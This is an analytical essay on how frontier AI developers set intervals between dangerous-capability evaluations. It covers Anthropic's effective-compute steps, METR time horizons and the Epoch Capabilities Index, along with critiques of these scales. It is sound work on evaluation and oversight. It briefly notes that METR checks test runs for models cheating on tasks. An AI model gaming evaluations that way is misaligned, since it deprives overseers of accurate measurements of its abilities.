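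The size of a step depends on which design is the baseline. Suppose the loss E falls with training compute C as C^(−0.10) for an old design and as C^(−0.15) for a new one. Giving the new design four times as much compute reduces its loss by the same factor as giving the old design eight times as much, since 4^1.5 = 8. The same increase is therefore one fourfold step for the new design but equivalent to one and a half for the old. Gundlach and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress can look exponential relative to one baseline and zero relative to another.

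### Anthropic's fourfold steps

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It would also evaluate them every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

Anthropic worried that a model might pass a dangerous level before anyone noticed, because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. The company therefore aimed to make its tests trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the level of real concern. For example, in invented units, if the danger begins at 600, the tests would trigger at 100.

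| Effective compute | Warning tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Not triggered | Continue |
| 96 | Not triggered | Continue |
| 384 | Triggered | Pause unless the next level of protection is ready |

The model at 96 narrowly misses the trigger, which is nearly the worst case, but the next test still comes at 384, before the model reaches 600. Even the very worst case leaves a margin of 6/4, or 1.5 times, within which training can continue while the testers finish.

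This is the closest any of these policies has come to a flight test plan. It specified a control parameter, a step, a margin and a result that would stop the programme, but it had no continuation criterion in the flight tester's sense. Anthropic planned to forecast each model's abilities before training, but only to inform people such as its executives and board. A large difference between forecast and result would not by itself have required a pause.

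Improvements that did not come from training could also use up the margin. If someone found a way of prompting the model at 384 that was worth a doubling of effective compute, the model would perform like one at 768, well past the danger level. The three-month tests were meant to catch such cases. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous models might need tests after every doubling, or a larger buffer.

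A year later Anthropic dropped the buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need quantitative predictions later.

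The loss of the buffer was the more serious change. Anthropic kept the fourfold step but no longer specified how far the trigger had to be from the danger. Similarly, a pilot who knows the aircraft's speed, but not roughly where flutter begins, can still accelerate by 20 knots at a time without being able to tell whether 20 knots is a small step.

Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, kept this arrangement. Anthropic would carry out a comprehensive assessment if a model had gained fourfold or more in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains since the last assessment, or if six months of elicitation methods (fine-tuning, prompting and tools that bring out what a model can do) had accumulated. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary, though the executive in charge of the policy could order it. The executive could also limit the next step to less than fourfold if a model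 was only just below a threshold.

The company measured the second condition in calendar time because, it admitted, it did not yet have a metric for the effect of these improvements. Six months is a reasonable interval for a precaution, but the size of the step is unknown. Work on prompting and tools over that time could produce trivial or very large gains, and the policy would apply in the same way to both.

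### How many steps fit into a year

If effective compute grows by a factor G, the number of fourfold steps is

n = log G / log 4

At the ninefold annual growth that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its 2026 policy, there would be log 9 / log 4, or about 1.6, fourfold steps a year, which is one about every seven and a half months. At that rate, the six-month limit in version 2.2 would have required a new assessment before the fourfold limit did.

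The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a regression that relates the estimated ability of each model to its training compute and release date:

ability = k log F + b(Y − Y₀)

F is training compute, Y is the release date and Y₀ is the earliest release date in the data. The coefficient b measures how much ability rises each year at fixed compute, and exp(b/k) expresses that rise as an equivalent increase in compute, about 20-fold a year (95% confidence interval 7 to 40). Developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger computers together, so the regression can't separate their effects cleanly. Other methods in the paper give broadly similar figures.

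Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives a rough idea of the range.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Fourfold steps per year | Months per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 4.1× | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Anthropic's illustration | 9× | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Computation, with algorithms at 7× | 29× | 2.4 | 5.0 |
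| Computation, with algorithms at 20× | 82× | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Computation, with algorithms at 40× | 164× | 3.7 | 3.3 |

A developer using this rule might therefore need a full assessment once a year or once a quarter, depending on a quantity that researchers can't yet estimate as precisely as a flight test team needs to measure airspeed.

Developers can also take several steps at once. If one generation of models had a hundred times the effective compute of the last, the jump would span about 3.3 fourfold steps (log 100 / log 4). A developer that tested only the finished model would skip three test points.

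### What replaced the interval in 2026

Anthropic removed the fourfold rule from its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of its models and its measures against them. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

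When Anthropic announced the change, it gave no separate reason for dropping the interval, but it explained the problem with the thresholds that the tests were supposed to detect. Its models had clearly approached some of them, and the company often couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them. In biology, models did well on most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

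Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the same problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross.

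If there is no such line, there is nothing to measure a sixfold buffer from. More frequent tests wouldn't help either, since a developer can take very small steps and still not know whether the last one was safe. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic was under enormous pressure to find that its models had not crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have required the company to pause or slow down (a commitment it has since given up). He doesn't think this pressure led to unreasonable judgements, but it is still a good reason to let someone other than the developer interpret the test results.

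If effective compute grows ninefold a year, three to six months of progress multiplies it by between 1.7 and 3, which is less than the old fourfold step, so the new schedule isn't necessarily slower. But a calendar interval doesn't shorten when progress accelerates. Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a sign of dramatic acceleration. At that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months. The company would then depend on its unquantified judgement that a model was significantly more capable.

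The timing has changed in another way. Under the 2023 rule, the developer had to test a model during training before continuing much further. A Risk Report covers models the company has already deployed, publicly or internally, as of a date up to 30 days before publication. It may influence the next decision, but it doesn't require the developer to pause training and examine the model.

### Testing partway through a training run

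Developers routinely save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, during training. They can test the checkpoints to divide one large jump in training compute into smaller steps without training a series of smaller models.

If the hundredfold jump comes entirely from extra compute, used at a steady rate over 100 days, the new model matches its predecessor's compute after one day. Tests at four, 16 and 64 times that amount would fall on days 4, 16 and 64. The first two tests are 12 days apart, and the second and third are 48 days apart. In version 2.2, Anthropic aimed to finish an assessment within about a month. A team could do that after day 16, or after day 64 with a few days left in the run, but not between days 4 and 16.

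Unlike a small finished model, however, a checkpoint hasn't yet been through the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that performance may not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a run. Testers who simply question the checkpoint may therefore underestimate what it could do. Anthropic's answer was to fine-tune the checkpoint before testing it, and perhaps, for more dangerous models, to carry out the full fine-tuning each time. Fine-tuning improves the measurement but makes each step more expensive.

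The published policies vary widely in how much of this they promise. METR, in its December 2025 survey, quotes the following commitments:

- Microsoft runs a first, quick assessment during pre-training, another when pre-training ends and another before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months.
- Amazon evaluates models during training and before deployment. Meta begins with a "first checkpoint" and tests further if the model does well enough.
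- OpenAI selects a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.
- Google DeepMind may test when a pre-training or later training run ends, and may test several candidate versions of a model.
- Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims for quarterly evaluations, and earlier ones if performance has increased sixfold. It regards the amount of computation as an indicator of performance.

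These are policy statements, so they don't prove that each company carried out the tests. Only Naver's rule and Anthropic's old one define a step by its size. The others define it by stage of development, and training compute may differ greatly between two stages.

### Abilities that training compute misses

An AI model can become much more capable in several ways that require almost no additional training compute. A pilot who holds the same speed and altitude doesn't expect the aircraft to become much more powerful overnight.

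Developers continue to train a model after pre-training, including through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. They can add the compute this uses to the total, but an operation used there may not have the same effect as one used in pre-training. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it dangerous. An extra 1% of compute is less than a hundredth of a fourfold step. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company planned to track effective compute during pre-training and to cover later improvements with the six-month rule.

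The best available measure of how much reinforcement learning and tools add is indirect. The regression in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes to the passage of time all improvement in newer models at the same training compute. Its 20-fold annual figure therefore includes better pre-training methods as well as whatever developers did after pre-training, but it still shows how much a developer would miss by counting only training operations.

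Compute used while a model is answering can matter as much as training compute. Suppose it solves a certain programming problem in 10% of independent attempts. In 10 attempts, it has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct solution, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. In 30 attempts the chance is 96%, with no change to the model or its training compute. The user must be able to recognise a correct solution, which is easy if running the program shows whether it works.

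Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used best-of-N sampling or had not asked the model to reason in writing before it answered. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. According to METR, OpenAI regards any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. This position is sound, but it means that the capability measured at each test point may rise after the team has moved on, possibly because a customer with a larger budget gets more out of the model than the developer did.

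Tools have a similar effect. METR notes that a model may do considerably better if it can run code or search the web, or if engineers build better software around it. A count of training operations does not reflect any of these changes.

Models trained with equal compute can also differ in how dangerous they are, most obviously because one design may learn more efficiently than another. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that, at the scale common in 2017, an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach the same performance. Models can also learn through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, covers distilled models whose capabilities increase unexpectedly, even though such a model may be small and need little compute to train.

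Effective compute accounts for some of these differences, but it can still miss a large gain in one dangerous subject. Suppose biology makes up 1% of the text on which a developer measures loss, and better biological data reduces E on that part by 20%. If E was the same for every subject beforehand, the average falls by only 0.2%. On the curve used earlier, this would register as an increase of about 2% in effective compute, even though the model may have improved greatly in the one subject that worried the testers.

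In version 2.2, Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on a weighted mixture of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. This would make an improvement in biology easier to detect, provided biology had enough weight in the mixture. It also shifts the method from counting computation towards testing particular abilities. The company called the approach an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

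The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also in METR's survey, lists training compute as one of several possible triggers for lighter tests. The others include elapsed time, stages of development, run-time compute, and changes in who can use the model or what it can act on. This is a better use of compute than making it the sole measure of a step. A developer can count operations reliably enough to decide when to test again, but the count doesn't measure how close the model is to being dangerous.

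## Measured ability as the scale: capability indexes and time horizons

Developers can measure a finished model's capability by testing it, but not by counting the operations used to train it. If tests could place models on a reliable scale of ability, a small step could be defined as a small rise on that scale, however the developer achieved it. Researchers have built two prominent scales. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. METR's time horizon measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take humans.

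### How the index joins benchmarks together

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. A weak model and a much weaker one both score near zero, and a strong model and a much stronger one both score near 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits one formula, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, to many benchmarks of different difficulty:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m,b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, as a fraction between 0 and 1. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope α_b measures how steeply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The link function σ converts the result into a score. It is the S-shaped logistic curve

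σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Turning the formula round gives a model's position from its score, s:

C_m − D_b = ln(s/(1 − s)) / α_b

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model about one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. A score of 88% puts a model about two units above it, since ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The two models are about three units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

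Two models that took different benchmarks can be compared if a third model took both. In this example, with invented scores, benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 1, and P's difficulty is set at 0.

| Model | Score on P | Score on Q | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 5 |

Model B scores 12% on Q, which puts Q's difficulty two units above B's capability, at 4. Model C scores 73% on Q, which puts C's capability at 5, six units above A's. Neither benchmark alone could have measured that gap, because A would score below 1% on Q and C would score above 99% on P.

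The answer depends on Q's slope. If the slope were 2, Q's difficulty would be 3 and C's capability 3.5, and the gap between B and C would shrink from 3 units to 1.5. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so the method needs several models with scores on both benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. As new results arrive, a model's estimated capability may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

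The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and the slopes halved. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between the two reference models correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

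### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's 50% horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

The version of the task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four human attempts.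 For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI model then attempts every task six times, with tools for running code and similar work. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's 50% horizon. The left-hand side is the log odds of success, which fall by β each time the task doubles in length. This is the same logistic curve as in the Epoch index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

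For a model with a horizon of four hours and β = 0.7 (invented values), the curve gives the following chances of success.

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

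The measured growth rate of time horizons depends on the start date. METR published these doubling times in January 2026, and the annual growth is calculated from them.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR updated its measurements in November 2026 and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to the 131-day figure.

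### Running out of tasks

Time horizons have become hardest to measure for the strongest models, which matter most to a team expanding an envelope. In the January version, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the expanded set as "nearly saturated".

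In March 2026, for example, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Comparing two models is somewhat safer than relying on either figure alone, because both attempt largely the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks affects both. But the comparison doesn't remove the uncertainty for a developer that needs to know how far a model is from a fixed limit.

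In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If the model's horizon had been much longer than that, METR's tests could not have shown how much longer.

The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was METR's attempt to extend its measurements, and it warns that measurement is getting harder. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

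These additions make the test more like real research, but they also make it harder to use for measurement. A program can check thousands of software results the same way each time, while research staff who judge the usefulness of an evaluation work more slowly and may disagree. Timing several experts on a task that takes each of them months is also impractical.

### Whether equal differences are equal steps

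The researcher Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in an August 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite. Lewis accepts that these scales can rank models roughly correctly, but denies that their intervals mean anything in terms of ability. If five points on an index, unlike ten degrees on a thermometer, can be a trivial difference at one point on the scale and an enormous one at another, a developer that never advances by more than five points at a time may still take a dangerously large step.

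Time horizons show the problem most plainly, because the size of an upgrade depends on whether it is counted in hours or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. If ability were proportional to hours, that one upgrade would have added more ability than the entire history of AI before it. Lewis finds this absurd, and it's hard to disagree. Counted in doublings, the upgrade is one step of ordinary size among many, but growth then looks close to a straight line instead of exponential, and the measurements don't show which picture is right. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the exponential curve reflects how people work as much as how AI improves.

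The link function determines the size of the unit in the Epoch index. The index uses a logistic curve by convention, and Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. The calculation below compares three of them on a single benchmark, with a rise in the score from 50% to 88% counted as one step in each row.

| Link function | 27% to 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% |
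|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Normal distribution | 0.52 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Asymmetric (complementary log-log) | 0.71 | 1 | 0.69 |

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree about the middle of the benchmark but differ near the top, and on the asymmetric curve the last rise is only about half as large as on the logistic one. Epoch's use of many overlapping benchmarks reduces this problem, because a model near the top of one will often be near the middle of another. Lewis also regards the choice of curve as a relatively minor problem, and notes that replacing index values with simple ranks gives similar overall results, with a correlation of about 0.97.

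Lewis is more worried that benchmarks change along with the models. People write new benchmarks to distinguish current and upcoming models, and test whatever those models are getting good at. In the example with models A, B and C, the distance to the newest model depended on the slope of the newest benchmark. The formula can estimate a steeper slope, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, shifted or stretched. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suits the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. Some of the acceleration the index shows in 2024 may therefore come from the choice of tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may simply have been a real advance.

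### Testing the argument

The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian provide the best empirical check of Lewis's argument, using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian drop this assumption. They estimate each task's difficulty from the AIs' successes and failures as well as from the time it takes humans, then examine how difficulty rises with that time.

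Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from about two minutes to 30, so a jump in horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. When Nguyen and Fithian allow for this, their curves predict results on held-out tasks better on all 12 measures they tried, mostly because the curves better describe AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes. A developer that counted doublings while its AIs were in this range would have thought it was advancing quickly when each doubling was a rather small step.

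Over the rest of the range, however, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, those estimates almost coincided with METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). So for software tasks of this kind, a doubling was a fairly even unit across most of the range, more even than Lewis's argument would suggest. But the result covers tasks only up to about 30 hours. Developers would need the unit to hold for longer tasks too, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why those should follow the same line.

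Intervals on the estimated ability scale are meaningful in a limited sense, because a one-unit increase multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor on every task in the set. If the factor is 2.7, a one-unit increase raises the model's success rate from 1% to about 2.7% on one task and from 50% to about 73% on another. Lewis responds that scales of this type measure how well a model does these tasks, and that nobody knows how that relates to ability in general.

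A flight test engineer might be less troubled by this than Lewis is, because airspeed isn't proportional to danger either. Air pressure on a wing grows with the square of speed, so accelerating from 240 to 260 knots adds two-thirds more pressure than accelerating from 140 to 160. Engineers can still use knots because they know the equation that connects speed to load, and can shorten the steps where the load rises faster. A capability scale with uneven intervals would be usable in the same way if someone knew how to convert scores into risk. No such equation exists for AI, which is a bigger problem than the uneven intervals.

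The available comparisons with real work suggest that the relationship isn't simple. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts index values into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compares them with what OpenAI and Google report about their internal use of AI. The horizons inferred from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. A doubling on the benchmark therefore corresponded to less than a doubling at work, so a developer couldn't correct for the gap by dividing by a fixed ratio. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the comparisons are between different kinds of task and the benchmark figures are themselves inferred from the index.

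*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest index values of any models, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A benchmark score can thus overestimate practical ability. The index can also underestimate ability, which is worse for safety. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value while being very capable in its own field. Whether any single number can cover so many abilities is a separate problem from how large its units are.

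### What remains after rescaling

Lewis's objection applies less to a judgement that needs only the order of the models. If a new model scores below an older, safely released one, no stretching of the scale will change that. Order is enough for the Frontier Model Forum's comparison with an older model, but not for expanding the envelope.

Sudden changes of speed also survive many rescalings. Suppose x is a model's value on one scale and y = g(x) is its value on another, where g is any smooth, rising function. The rates of progress over time, t, are related by

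dy/dt = g′(x) · dx/dt

When progress changes speed, x is the same just before and just after, so g′(x) is too. If progress doubles in speed on one scale, it therefore doubles at the same moment on the other. This is a real reply to Lewis, and it supports using such scales as an alarm. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has since estimated that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

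The reply has limits because a rate has to be measured over a period of time, and over several months the scale may stretch by different amounts before and after the change. A scale can also bend where easier and harder tests meet. Lewis suspects such a bend in METR's task set, where very short tasks give way to longer ones. Models reached that point in about 2024, when both METR's chart and the Epoch index bend upwards. If Lewis is right, the agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it looks.

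Doubling times are more robust than the horizons themselves, at least to errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for people who failed at a task, tasks that few people attempted, and tasks for which METR had only an estimated time. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. This is expected, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon and doesn't affect the growth between models. An error that increases with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

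Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, and METR considers the new set an improvement. Still, a developer that had set a safety limit in minutes would have had to move the limit or find that some unchanged models were now closer to it.

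### Reading the scale after the step

A developer cannot choose an index value or a time horizon the way a pilot chooses an airspeed. The pilot sets the throttle, sees the airspeed change within moments, and can stop short of the planned speed if the aircraft is approaching it too fast. The developer chooses data, training methods and an amount of computation, then tests the resulting model to learn how capable it is.

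Testing a model usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR has to connect the model to suitable tools, adjust them on a small set of practice tasks, run about 1,000 attempts, and then look for cases in which the model cheated. The delay alone would be tolerable, since major models come months apart. The more important problem is that the model already exists when testing begins.

Developers could forecast a model's time horizon, but this is hard even for people who know the scale well. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be less than about 15 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

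Measured ability is therefore more like the damping of the wing in a flight test than the speed of the aircraft, because the team observes it after each step and compares it with a prediction. It can still limit the next step. For example, a developer could test several checkpoints from a training run and release only one that scores no more than five points above its last public model. This would limit only what the public receives. The stronger checkpoints would remain on the company's computers, where staff might use them and outsiders might try to steal them.

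## Whether AI capability has few dimensions and known limits

Limiting each release to a gain of five index points would restrain a model's abilities only if one number captured most of them. An aircraft's flight envelope has only a few dimensions, and designers calculate the limit of each before the first flight. Researchers have looked for similar dimensions in AI by studying how scores on different benchmarks are correlated. They usually find very few dimensions, but they have not found an upper limit for any of them.

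### Finding axes in a table of scores

The usual method is principal component analysis. It starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescaled so that every column has the same spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, and its share of the variance is the fraction of the table's total variation that it accounts for. Each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in biology and programming, the first component is close to a plain average of the benchmarks and has a large share. Factor analysis is similar, but it first sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark.

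If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If every pair among 15 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first principal component would explain 75% of the variance, compared with 7% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

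A table that covers many years will show high correlations almost automatically, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that this applies to its own figures.

### One large component

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was general ability, the second leaned towards mathematics and code, and the third was mostly programming. Within a family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. It gave a smooth measure across at least five orders of magnitude of compute, far more than most single benchmarks can cover.

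A test team would welcome a scale like that, but Ruan and colleagues based it on models straight from pre-training, which answered fairly simple questions with simple prompts. They left out fine-tuning and heavy computation at answer time, which are now two of the main ways to improve a model.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses newer and more varied tests, and its first component explains only about half the variance. The second component was borderline significant compared with the components of random tables of the same shape. Models score high on it if they are good at operating a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in the table's many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have strengthened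 such patterns.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although training on that data might improve other abilities too.

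In a deep world, a test team would need only one measure, because a rise in mathematical ability would indicate a rise in biological ability. But no developer could build a model that was strong in mathematics and lacked dangerous knowledge of biology. In a contingent world, the developer could leave that knowledge out, but would have to test for it separately because the general score might hardly change if someone added it back.

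*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether the first component is weakening. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores are missing, so the main analysis uses 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component explains 90% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 60% typical of intelligence tests on people. Removing the general improvement over time reduces this to 77%. The share also falls from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes this fall to developers beginning to specialise.

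That decline was calculated from seven models in each period. The earlier period was twice as long, so more of the general improvement may remain in its data. A later figure of 64% comes from only four models. A second component is never statistically significant in Krakauer's own test.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce negative correlations. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation is close to −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs of benchmarks that still vary together are more informative. These are competition mathematics with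 graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Why the counts disagree

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variance and don't claim that eight is the correct number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this result as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

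The number of dimensions found depends partly on how strict the rule for counting them is. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied a strict rule to 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard. The rule kept one factor, and the first component explained 79% of the variance. Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the others. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The average did better than the three factors when the prediction methods were based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well. These scores probably have more than one dimension, but the others are too weak for the strict rule to detect with 96 models.

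A model's abilities can be uneven even when one dimension explains most of the variation between models. If the first component explains 79% of the variance, the remaining 21% corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.46 standard deviations (√0.21) on a benchmark. A model that is average overall will therefore often score well above average on one benchmark and well below average on another.

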